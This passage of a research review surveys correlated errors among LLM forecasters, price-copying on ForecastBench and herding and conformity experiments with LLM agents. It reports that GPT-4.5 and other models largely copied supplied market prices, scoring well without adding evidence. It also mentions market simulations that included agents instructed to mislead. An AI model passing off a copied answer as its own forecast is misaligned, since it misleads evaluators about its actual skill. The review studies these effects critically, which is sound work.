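- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses.

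| Source | Models | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Begin and colleagues increased the number of copies from five to 40, but neither accuracy nor the effective number changed much. Kohli's panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. Differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of that gap. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven.

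The stronger models in Hossain and colleagues' tests were right more often, but a larger share of their errors coincided. Using models from different companies made little difference, with an average correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than a majority vote of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (91.5% against 93.3%), because the small models' errors were more independent but also much more frequent.

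An average correlation can also hide shared failures. In one test, Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that a group of judges with the same weakness failed together. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority's decisions became less reliable.

### Shared errors in real forecasts

Most of those tests used questions with known answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 Metaculus questions and reported an average error correlation of 0.77. That number overstates how similar the models' forecasts are, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. Two programs that made unrelated random forecasts, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, would have an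 error correlation of about 0.74 on questions that resolve yes half the time. The reported figure correctly implies that averaging the three models would help little, but part of the reason is luck in the outcomes, which no forecaster could remove.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of what an extra forecaster adds. The researchers tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but removing it from the best team lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, since their forecasts were similar enough for one to replace the other. The researchers chose and scored the teams on the same questions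 and gave no confidence intervals, so the order of the models is more reliable than the sizes of the effects.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested whether a program could learn to exploit such differences. Fifteen LLMs without internet access answered 254 questions from the prediction market Manifold. The main test used the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. The plain average of the models had a Brier score of 0.313. Averaging log-odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts, did worse, scoring 0.360 for the ten larger models against 0.312 for their plain average. A method suited to independent, well-calibrated forecasters therefore reduced accuracy here.

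Douven then fitted a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each model, to 160 older questions. On the 94 newer ones it scored 0.241, better than any individual model. The size of a model's weight tended to increase with the independence of its errors (a rank correlation of 0.48) and had almost no relationship with its accuracy (−0.08). Nine models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven concludes that the benefit came from combining different patterns of error rather than from relying on the best models.

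This is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. With 15 models, a rank correlation of 0.48 falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the plain average was worse than that and the regression was only slightly better. Douven also found a formula, based on the difference between two models' forecasts, that scored 0.243. It can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%, so it may have done well largely by staying near 50%.

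### Separating copying from similar training

Most of the models in these experiments answered alone, so they could not have copied one another's answers at the time. Asking the same model again reduces random variation but not the mistakes it shares with other models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured both in 15 models that estimated unknown quantities. A model's repeated answers were almost uncorrelated once its average error on each question was subtracted. Different models' average errors had a correlation of about 0.65 after adjustments for extreme values.

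It is unclear which part of training is responsible. Begin and colleagues blame preference optimization, which trains a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. In one pair of otherwise similar 8-billion-parameter models, the correlation between copies was 0.56 before this step and 0.80 after it. Hossain and colleagues tried a different training method on three small models and found that the correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, although their training run was short. Common ancestry doesn't reliably predict shared errors either. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among models from the same company, but *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found no more among models with a shared pre-training lineage than among others.

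Models with quite different training can still make correlated errors when they share evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three AI agents that decided how market questions had turned out. Their error correlations were between 0.53 and 0.69, typically because the retrieved evidence was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. Giving the agents better documents would help with such errors, but replacing one of the models might not.

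Researchers can estimate how much copying adds to error correlation by running the same systems with and without access to one another's answers. In a rough comparison based on Begin and colleagues' results, copies of Llama had an error correlation of 0.59 when they ran separately and 0.70 in markets where they could see the price. Most of the correlation was therefore present without any contact. Copying may not explain all of the increase, because the market runs also included agents instructed to mislead.

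Spiro tested whether people were copying LLM forecasts, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those of the LLMs, but Spiro found no clear effect after allowing for the crowd's general movement towards the outcome. Some copying remains possible, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated.

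The distinction affects what a reader can do about an error. Someone who learns that three forecasts of 80% came from one memo can correct the combined odds from 64:1 to 4:1. If three models read different documents but misinterpret them in the same way, a list of their sources will not reveal the problem. The two causes can also reinforce each other. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) models how an LLM decides whether to accept an outside answer. When two sources are wrong equally often, the LLM adopts more wrong answers from the one whose mistakes resemble its own.

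## What AI forecasters do when shown a price or a crowd forecast

An AI forecaster that sees a market price can copy it, ignore it or revise it using other information. Its score may not show which it did, because a forecaster that copies an accurate price also scores well. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, which supplies a price or crowd forecast with half of its questions and runs some models with and without it.

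### A price ten days out of date

ForecastBench issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and conflict statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. When the organizers compile the questions, they record the current price or crowd forecast (both called "price" here) for each market question and send it out with the question. Forecasts are due about ten days later.

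A system that copies the supplied price is therefore copying an old one. If the organizers had recorded the merger contract at 40 cents a week before the mistaken article appeared, the system would have avoided the error by luck. Usually, though, the delay makes the copied forecast less accurate. Over 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found that the supplied prices had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for prices on the day forecasts were due (lower is better).

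ForecastBench has two main leaderboards. On the baseline leaderboard, models get neither a price nor tools. On the tournament leaderboard, they get the price and may also search the web, combine several models or use other aids. A tournament system with web access could look up the current price, which would make the distinction between the two leaderboards less clear.

### A model that mostly repeated the price

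In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, who work on ForecastBench at the Forecasting Research Institute, published the clearest report of copying, *How well can large language models predict the future?* OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best LLM on the benchmark's market questions, even though several newer models had been added since its release. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Bastani and his colleagues concluded that GPT-4.5 and several other LLMs "simply copy" the prices they see.

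GPT-4.5 had no access to news in these tests, and models without news do badly when they aren't shown the market price, so it is hard to see how it could have matched the market so closely without relying on the price. A high correlation alone would not establish this, because well-informed forecasters often agree, especially on ForecastBench, where about half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. The finding covers one model from early 2025, and newer systems with search tools may behave differently.

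Copying also made progress harder to see, because a new model that submits the same price as its predecessor gets the same score even if it is better at forecasting. The best models' Brier scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year on the tournament leaderboard and by 0.036 a year on the baseline leaderboard.

### What a copier would score

The copier baseline is the score a system would get by submitting the supplied price unchanged. Dominus calculated it in August 2026 from ForecastBench's own scoring rule. For each market question, the rule takes the squared error of the forecast and subtracts the squared error of the price on the due date. The average of these differences, *a*, is negative for a forecaster who beats the due-date price. The published index is

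100 × (1 − √(*a* + *C*)),

where *C* is the average squared error of the due-date price over all resolved market questions. On 11 August it was 0.0769. Submitting the due-date price would give *a* = 0 and an index of 72.26. The supplied price was worse by 0.0076, which gives 70.93.

| Forecaster | Squared error compared with the due-date price (*a*) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | about +0.158 | 51.5 |
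| The same models, with the price | about +0.025 | 68.1 |
| Supplied price, unchanged | +0.0076 | 70.93 |
| Due-date price | 0 | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |

Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records, and Cassi AI is a company that builds forecasting systems.

The first two rows come from an experiment in which ForecastBench gave its own models the same questions with and without the price. Without the price, the models did barely better than always answering 50%, which scores 50 on the index. Adding the price improved 29 of 30 runs, typically by about 16 points. The models still scored below the copier baseline, so their changes to the price made the forecasts worse on average.

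An earlier result supports the same conclusion. *AIA Forecaster* reports that on 76 market questions from ForecastBench's first round, the price alone had a Brier score of 0.096. The best LLM in the original study, which had the price in its prompt, scored 0.109 on these questions. Another LLM did better on them, matching the price's score of 0.096.

Dominus reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. The post's opening describes this as losing to the price they were given, but the calculation uses the due-date price, which nobody was shown. An entry that exactly copied the price it was shown would lose to the due-date price by 0.0076 on average, and with enough questions it would also count as significantly worse. The copier baseline is a fairer standard. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 fell short of it, scoring 70.93 or less, although some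 may have done so only by chance.

An entry can also beat the copier baseline without adding any evidence, by looking up a fresher price. If it did this at the last moment, its expected index would be close to 72.26. Thirty-five entries score between the copier baseline and 72.26, and 34 score above both.

Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the due-date price by a statistically significant margin (*p* = 0.004 and 0.017), and neither result remains significant after correcting for the 527 entries tested. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is more convincing for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's main human comparison from the start. Cassi's system attracted attention because it had just done well on many of the same questions, so luck could have helped it both times.

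Dominus also warns that a forecast close to the market price was not necessarily copied from it. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. It may have repeated the supplied price, found a newer one online or reached a similar answer from other evidence. Outside teams do not publish their prompts, and ForecastBench has not run their systems with and without the price.

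Human forecasters saw the market prices too. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." But on the 57 resolved market questions from their round, the superforecasters' median forecast had a lower (better) Brier score than the market price on the due date, 0.083 compared with 0.100. They seem to have used the price as a starting point and improved on it.

The copier baseline implements a 2025 proposal by Paleka and colleagues. An LLM may match the crowd simply by finding its forecasts, so they suggested measuring how much a system improves on the crowd, which is also the incentive human forecasters have. Evaluators could then give every system the crowd forecast, since repeating it would earn no credit.

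### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI could now forecast as well as the best human forecasters. He relied partly on what company founders had told him, including one whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Trading profits would be good evidence that an AI isn't just copying the market price, because a system that only repeats the price has no reason to trade. But founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it.

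The Forecasting Research Institute responded two weeks later with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system led the AI entries on the tournament leaderboard. Its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from the superforecasters' (*p* = 0.41), and neither did that of entries from xAI (*p* = 0.15 and 0.16) and Google DeepMind (*p* = 0.14). Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute said no identified AI system had done before.

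A high *p*-value means that the data do not rule out equal accuracy, but they may not rule out a sizeable difference either. The institute said that the results were more consistent with equal accuracy than with AI superiority, and that the comparison was becoming less reliable because superforecasters had last taken part in 2024.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing steadily improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The human forecasters had worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. In April, the company had already complained in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that people and AI systems were answering different questions, so any comparison depended on a statistical adjustment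 for difficulty.

The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but these objections are reasonable. The index is also easy to misread over time. In April, Good Judgment could cite a score of 80.3 for superforecasters on market questions, against 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to *C*, which had risen by 37% as harder questions resolved. The change lowers everyone's index and does not affect the ranking, but a reader who compared an AI score from August with the human score from April would underestimate the AI system.

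Good Judgment also complained that the institute had not said whether the leading systems were copying prices. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that three of the leading systems, Cassi's system, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, include the crowd forecast in their prompts for market questions. But copying alone is unlikely to explain Cassi's result, since its index of 76.6 was well above what either the supplied price or the due-date price would have scored. The complaint is a stronger reason to doubt that these systems would do equally well where no price exists.

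Murphy tested this more directly by comparing AI systems with a simple rule that used no LLM and submitted the market price for market questions and a historical base rate for dataset questions. Only Murphy's own agent beat the rule by a statistically significant margin overall, 3.4 index points. On market questions alone, its 2.3-point lead was not statistically significant, and Grok and Foresight-32B scored slightly below the price. But there were only 200 market questions, and some entrants had answered just half of them, so the test could easily have missed a modest advantage over the price.

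Good Judgment described a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment argued that such a system cannot resist a market overreaction, because it will move whenever the market does. This is right if the system has no other evidence to weigh against the price.

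The company's evidence that its own forecasters do better is weaker. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market probability was in the low 90s. When the event happens, a forecast of 92% has a Brier score of 0.006 and a forecast of 100% scores a perfect 0, so being certain improved their score very little on that question.

The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which should remove the problem of the old human forecasts. Until the new forecasts have been scored, the ForecastBench comparison uses the ones from 2024. On 19 November, Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* still cited the July post as evidence of parity.

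Metaculus provides more recent human forecasts, from professionals who answer the same questions as bots in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was far from significant (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The narrow gap is better evidence of near-parity between teams than the ForecastBench result, because it does not depend on old forecasts or on an adjustment between different sets of questions.

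### When an LLM's forecast adds to the price

A forecast can be less accurate than the price and still be useful alongside it. Suppose *m* is the price, *p* is the LLM's forecast and *o* is the outcome. A mixture gives the LLM a weight of *w* and the price a weight of 1 − *w*. The value of *w* that minimizes the Brier score is

*w* = average of (*o* − *m*)(*p* − *m*) / average of (*p* − *m*)²,

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The LLM deserves some weight if its departures from the price tend to be in the direction of the outcome. This happens whenever its Brier score exceeds the market's by less than the average squared gap between their forecasts. A copier never departs from the price, so mixing in its forecast changes nothing.

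In the merger example, the price was 70% and the filing supported 40%. Over many cases like this, the formula would give full weight to a system that read the filing and answered 40%. It would give no weight to the AI forecaster that answered 72%, because it moved slightly above the price when the filing supported a lower number.

*AIA Forecaster* estimates the best weights for averaging its system's forecasts with market prices, using 1,610 forecasts made at five dates for each of 322 active prediction markets. The system had a Brier score of 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. The best mixture gave the system a weight of 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) and scored 0.106, better than either alone. These figures imply a root-mean-square difference of about 21 percentage points between the system's forecasts and the prices, so the system was clearly not copying them. On average, its disagreements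 with the market contained some information that the prices did not reflect.

The result was different on the 76 ForecastBench market questions, where the system scored 0.075 and received a weight of 0.87, and adding the price made the forecast slightly worse. That score matches the one the system achieved with the price in its prompt, so its forecasts probably already reflected most of the information in the price.

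A further experiment on those 76 questions separated the effect of the price from that of searching for news:

| | No search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Price withheld | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Price supplied | 0.103 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. An LLM that had the price but could not search did worse, like ForecastBench's baseline models. With search it did much better, presumably because it had evidence to base its changes on.

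These were tests on past events, in which searches can return news from after the forecast date. The researchers estimated that 1.65% of search results did so, and removing suspicious results hardly changed the system's score on the wider benchmark. They also tested the system on live markets without showing it the prices. On the 64 markets that had closed by the end of the test, the system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was real.

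For 1,750 markets that were still open, they scored the forecasts against the market price instead. The system's average squared distance from the price was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without it. They reasoned correctly that a skilled forecaster would usually be fairly close to a good price, but this method favours forecasters that copy the price, as ForecastBench's original scoring of open questions did.

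### Asking a model to revise the price

How a prompt presents the price also matters. In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied Kalshi markets on whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call, such as Apple saying "streaming". They gave GPT-5.1 the transcript of the company's previous call, recent news and the market price from a week before the call. In one prompt, they listed the price as another piece of information. In a second, they told the model to decide whether the price was too high, too low or fair, and to lean towards the price when uncertain. The second prompt treats the price as a prior, a starting belief that new evidence can change.

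| Forecast | Brier score on 856 markets |
|---|---|
| Transcript and news, without the price | 0.1991 |
| Price added as plain information | 0.1674 |
| Price as a prior to revise | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% market price, 30% revised forecast | 0.1392 |

Telling the model to revise the price helped considerably, but its forecasts were still less accurate than the price. Only the mixture beat the market, and by just 0.001. By a rough calculation, that is about one standard error even if all 856 markets were independent, and they came from only 70 earnings calls. The result is compatible with the LLM having added nothing. (One passage in the paper gives the market's score as 0.1441, which would make the advantage larger, but the tables all give 0.1402.)

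The researchers suggest that the model is most useful when the market is unsure. They looked at the 70 cases in which the model and the market favored opposite answers. When the price was between 50% and 70%, the model was closer to the outcome in 22 of 38 cases, which is not much better than a coin toss. At other prices it was closer in only 6 of 32, which is good evidence that the model should not overrule a confident market on this kind of question.

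Murphy found another way to help a model use the price, which is to have the agent keep a structured summary of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions it still has to answer. The agent updates the summary after each search. Without the summary, the version using Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 2.6 index points below the market price on market questions, even though it had the price and could search. Adding the summary raised its score by 5.3 points. The same change had no effect on GPT-5.4's score, and Murphy does not know why.

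The mixtures are simple to use, and the two studies gave the market similar weights, about two-thirds in one and 70% in the other. But a fixed weight reflects how reliable prices were on past questions and cannot be adjusted for a problem with a particular price. If a system read the filing in the merger example and answered 40%, a mixture with 70% of the weight on the market would give 61%. That is better than the market's own 70%, but most of the error remains. Someone who knew that the price depended on a misread filing would give it no weight.

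### What bot builders do with crowd forecasts

Many AI forecasters use other people's forecasts because their builders tell them to. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, published interviews in November with 15 people who had built 14 prize-winning bots for recent AI forecasting tournaments. Five bots had at some point anchored their forecasts on the platform's community forecast, and four had used prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket. Seven of the 14 had used one or both types of forecast. Builders who didn't win prizes may have different habits.

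One of the most successful builders said that human forecasts already include a lot of information, so he told his bot to start from the community forecast, consider how strong it was, and then adjust it according to how relevant and trustworthy the news seemed. This is close to the prompt that worked better in the earnings-call study, with the useful addition that the bot has to judge the quality of its starting point. He also found that a market's question often differed slightly from the one his bot had to answer, so even an accurate price could mislead the bot.

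The platform no longer gives bots its community forecast, so builders cannot use it as a starting point. Any bot that can search for prediction markets can still use them.

Several builders also used crowd forecasts to check their bots' work. The one who started from the community forecast mostly reviewed answers that were far from it, to see whether the bot was "being very smart or very dumb". This is a sensible way to save time, since builders have hundreds of pages of output to read and many bugs produce strange forecasts. But it can only find errors that the bot does not share with the crowd. In the merger example, a builder using this check would accept the mistaken 70% from a bot that copied it and be suspicious of a bot that had read the filing and answered 40%.

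Some bot builders thought community forecasts were becoming less useful as a standard. One said that comparing a bot with the crowd was limiting for anyone who hoped to beat it. According to Dhawka and colleagues, another said that AI-generated forecasts had affected the community forecast so much that it was no longer reliable for testing. But the remark they quote from him is only about how similar an LLM's answers are when someone rephrases a question, so it offers little direct support for that claim.

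His concern is plausible, but nobody in the study measured how much bots had influenced the crowd. Spiro's test found no clear sign of people copying LLMs, but its questions dated from before ChatGPT, when bots were not this good. If AI forecasts now make up a substantial part of the community forecast, testing a bot against it partly measures how well the bot agrees with other bots.

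## What happens when AI agents see one another's answers

If AI forecasters can see the crowd forecast they contribute to, each new answer may partly repeat earlier ones. Experiments on how readily LLMs copy one another have had mixed results. In one, LLM agents followed popularity much more than people had in a similar study. In another, LLM traders stuck to their own signals even when copying would have earned them more.

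### Recommending songs in parallel worlds

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs to download while seeing what others had downloaded. It replaced the people with 168,480 LLM agents and used 48 newly generated songs, presented only as titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. The agent picked four titles, read the lyrics to those songs and decided whether to recommend each one to others.

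The researchers ran 17 "worlds" for each of 13 models. In one independent world, 1,440 agents could not see each other's choices. In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far. In another eight worlds, with strong influence, the list also put the most recommended songs first. Every world started with zero recommendations.

The researchers measured how far the counts moved agents from independent judgement by comparing each song's share of recommendations in an influence world, *p*, with its share in the independent world, *q*. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all songs, which is zero when the shares match. Under strong influence, it averaged 1.19 across the models. With natural logarithms, the divergence would be about that large if songs with 30% of recommendations in the independent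 world received all of them in the influence world.

The average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The gap probably narrowed because people tend to choose from the top of a list whatever its order, which most of the models did not do.

Early choices had a lasting effect. In strong-influence worlds run with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, songs' shares among the first 30 agents had a correlation of 0.998 with their shares among the remaining 690. Songs' shares in these worlds had a correlation of only 0.118 with their shares in the independent world. The first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than independent appeal did in all 13 models under strong influence, and in 12 under weak influence. For people under weak influence, independent appeal was the better predictor (0.740 against 0.316).

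The researchers also tested for self-correction by checking whether the second half of the recommendations ranked songs more like the independent world than the first half had. Human choices did so in 15 of 16 worlds. LLM rankings moved closer in some cases and further away in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Some models may have had little to correct. For example, GPT-5's shares under strong influence already had a correlation of 0.815 with its independent ones. The lack of correction is more worrying in Gemma 3 4B, which had moved much further from its independent shares.

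More capable models herded less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where it just missed statistical significance. Models that reason before answering also did better, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence. Capability and reasoning are hard to separate as explanations with only 13 models, because the highest scorers were all reasoning models. The top scorer was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the study does not show how the strongest current models would behave.

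Changing the settings did not remove the effect. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four lowered the average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75. Making the non-reasoning models' output less random raised their average divergence slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75.

The experiment is good evidence that visible counts can change what a population of LLM agents chooses, but weaker evidence that the agents made mistakes, because there is no right answer about which song to recommend. The prompt also asked what agents would recommend to others, and a song's popularity is a reasonable clue to what others like. Each population used a single model, so a mixed group might behave differently. The human comparison is rough because the people in Music Lab listened to different songs and downloaded them instead of recommending them. Hashemi and colleagues treat it as a qualitative benchmark.

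### Traders who kept to their own signals

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a US Federal Reserve working paper, reports almost the opposite result. Hansen and Lee repeated a trading experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader can get a signal, white or blue, that is right 70% of the time. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing, and everyone sees the trades. Hansen and Lee used four LLMs as traders: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

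Before each trade, every agent said what it would do with a white signal and what it would do with a blue one. An agent that followed its signal would buy on white and sell on blue, while an agent in a cascade would make the same trade either way. The researchers used three pricing rules, which change whether copying makes sense.

| How the price behaves | Decisions in which herding would pay (LLMs) | Followed own signal: LLMs / professionals | Cascade trades: LLMs / professionals |
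|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts fully to each trade | None | 61% / 46% | 9% / 19% |
| Barely adjusts | 37% | 97% / 51% | 0% / 12% |
| Stays at 50 | 38% | Over 99% / not tested | 0% / not tested |

In the first case, the price already reflects earlier signals, so a trader should always follow their own signal. In the second, the market maker thinks most trades are random, as in Avery and Zemsky's model of herding. The fixed price recreates the classic cascade model, so a trader should start copying once one side is two trades ahead, but the LLMs almost never did.

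Even the LLMs' cascade trades went against the crowd, and their stated reasons suggest why. In about 63% of explanations, they calculated the asset's value from their own signal alone, which gives 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one. When earlier sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, one agent with a blue signal chose to buy because "the expected value is 30". But the price already reflected other traders' bad news. Combining the price with the blue signal puts the value at about 7, so the agent would lose about eight on average.

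The agents were therefore independent partly because they ignored useful evidence. People do the same in experiments, to a milder degree. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a review of many such experiments, which found that people follow their own information more often than they should. Relying on their own information costs traders money but helps everyone watching, the reverse of Banerjee's herd externality.

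Hansen and Lee could make the models herd only by stating in the prompt that following the herd was optimal. The models then herded about 58% of the time with the slow-moving price and 87% of the time with the fixed price, though Nova Pro still never herded with the slow-moving price. Telling an agent that it was a professional trader who maximized profits had little effect on herding.

Other changes in wording also affected the results. When the researchers made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way every time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. The four models differ so much that their average is a poor guide to how any other model would behave.

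### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation may be that a rising price discourages copying, whereas a rising recommendation count only makes a song look better. There must be another reason too, because Hansen and Lee's agents followed their own signals even more consistently when the price was fixed.

The kind of private evidence the agents had may be a better explanation. The traders knew that their signal was right 70% of the time, so they had a simple calculation to do. The song agents had to choose four titles from 48 before reading any lyrics, and their only private evidence was a persona's favourite genres. The recommendation count was probably the most informative thing on the list. It also determined which songs the agents read, and a song that nobody picked could not gain recommendations. The lower divergence when agents could read 12 songs fits this explanation.

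Differences between the models may also matter, since the two studies had no models in common. But the trading models were older than most of those in the song experiment, so one would expect them to copy more, given the link between capability and herding. The prompts also differed, and neither study gave the same model both tasks.

Vague evidence seems the more realistic case for AI forecasting. Nobody tells a forecaster that a regulator's filing is right 70% of the time, but the market price is an exact number. GPT-4.5, which stayed so close to ForecastBench's prices, had no news to weigh against them.

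The studies also measured different things. Hansen and Lee counted individual decisions in groups of eight, while Hashemi and colleagues measured what happened after hundreds of agents had built on one another's choices. If each agent is moderately inclined to follow others, the effect on the group can be large.

### How a majority can hold itself in place

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured when this happens. They gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opinions, such as gun control and gun rights. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw all the others' opinions and stated its own. The agents had no memory, even of their own previous answers. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

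Let *m* be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B. The chance that the next agent chooses A closely followed the formula

*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))],

where β is the pull of the majority and *h* is the model's own leaning towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses A 69% of the time. If 80% of the group supports B, that chance falls to 17%. For a large group, the formula implies that the final answer depends on the initial split. If B starts with more than about 72% support, the group settles at about 94% for B. If B starts with less, nearly everyone ends up choosing A.

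Gemma 3 27B could get trapped in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, the Gemini model on about 60%, and GPT-5 mini on about 30%. On one of the other pairs, groups running Gemma 3 27B always came to prefer renewable energy to fossil fuels, even when almost all the agents started out preferring fossil fuels.

A group could also keep an opinion after its source was gone. In one test, the researchers took a group of 50 agents and added 35 more that never changed their answer. The group switched sides and did not switch back when the researchers removed the 35. Something similar could happen in the merger example if the forecasters kept citing one another's 71% after the news site withdrew its article.

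De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models followed the majority more, although the difference was large in only one of the three model families they compared. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) had also linked capability to majority-following. This seems to contradict the song experiment, but De Marzo and colleagues turned off or minimized reasoning where models offered it. Their prompt also contained only other agents' opinions, so a model had nothing but the majority to respond to, however well it processed the prompt. Neither result justifies a general rule about whether better models copy more or less.

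### Predicting a cascade from one agent

If agents respond consistently to what they see, researchers should be able to test one and predict what a network of them will do. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tried this with 1,000 agents running Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after seeing how many of the accounts it followed had shared it.

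Whether an agent shared a post depended on how many contacts it had, as well as on the proportion of them who had shared it. When two of an agent's ten contacts had shared a post, the probability that the agent would share it was at most 1%. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. The content made the most difference when agents had few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared a post, the probability was 82% for a post supporting gun rights and at most 23% for each of the other three posts.

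Baumann and Starnini measured these probabilities by asking the model the same question 200 times for each combination. They also allowed for repeated exposure, since an agent reconsidered whenever another contact shared the post. If *f*(*i*) is the probability of sharing when *i* contacts have done so, the chance that an agent has shared by the time *m* contacts have is

1 − (1 − *f*(1))(1 − *f*(2)) … (1 − *f*(*m*)).

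An agent with a 10% chance of sharing a claim each time it sees it would have a 41% chance of sharing it after five exposures. A claim can therefore spread through repetition even if each exposure is unlikely to persuade an agent to share it.

Simulations based on these measurements closely matched the full LLM networks, including the share of initial supporters at which a post began to spread widely. Averaging over agents with different numbers of contacts gave much worse predictions. On one sparse network, the gun-rights post spread from 1.6% of agents to about 73%, a cascade that averaging failed to predict.

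The setup accounts for some of this success, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. The prompt also told them to maximize engagement, which is different from making an accurate forecast. Still, the results suggest that developers should test an agent with the inputs it will receive in use. A forecaster may respond differently to a market price alone than to a price, an average and an analyst's report that all agree.

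### When the majority is wrong

Factual questions can show whether following other agents makes a model less accurate. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested 12 models by showing them answers from seven peers. The table shows how often the models adopted a wrong answer as more peers disagreed with it.

| Dissenting peers (of seven) | Small models (up to 4 billion parameters) | Medium models (7–14 billion) | Large models (27 billion or more) |
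|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
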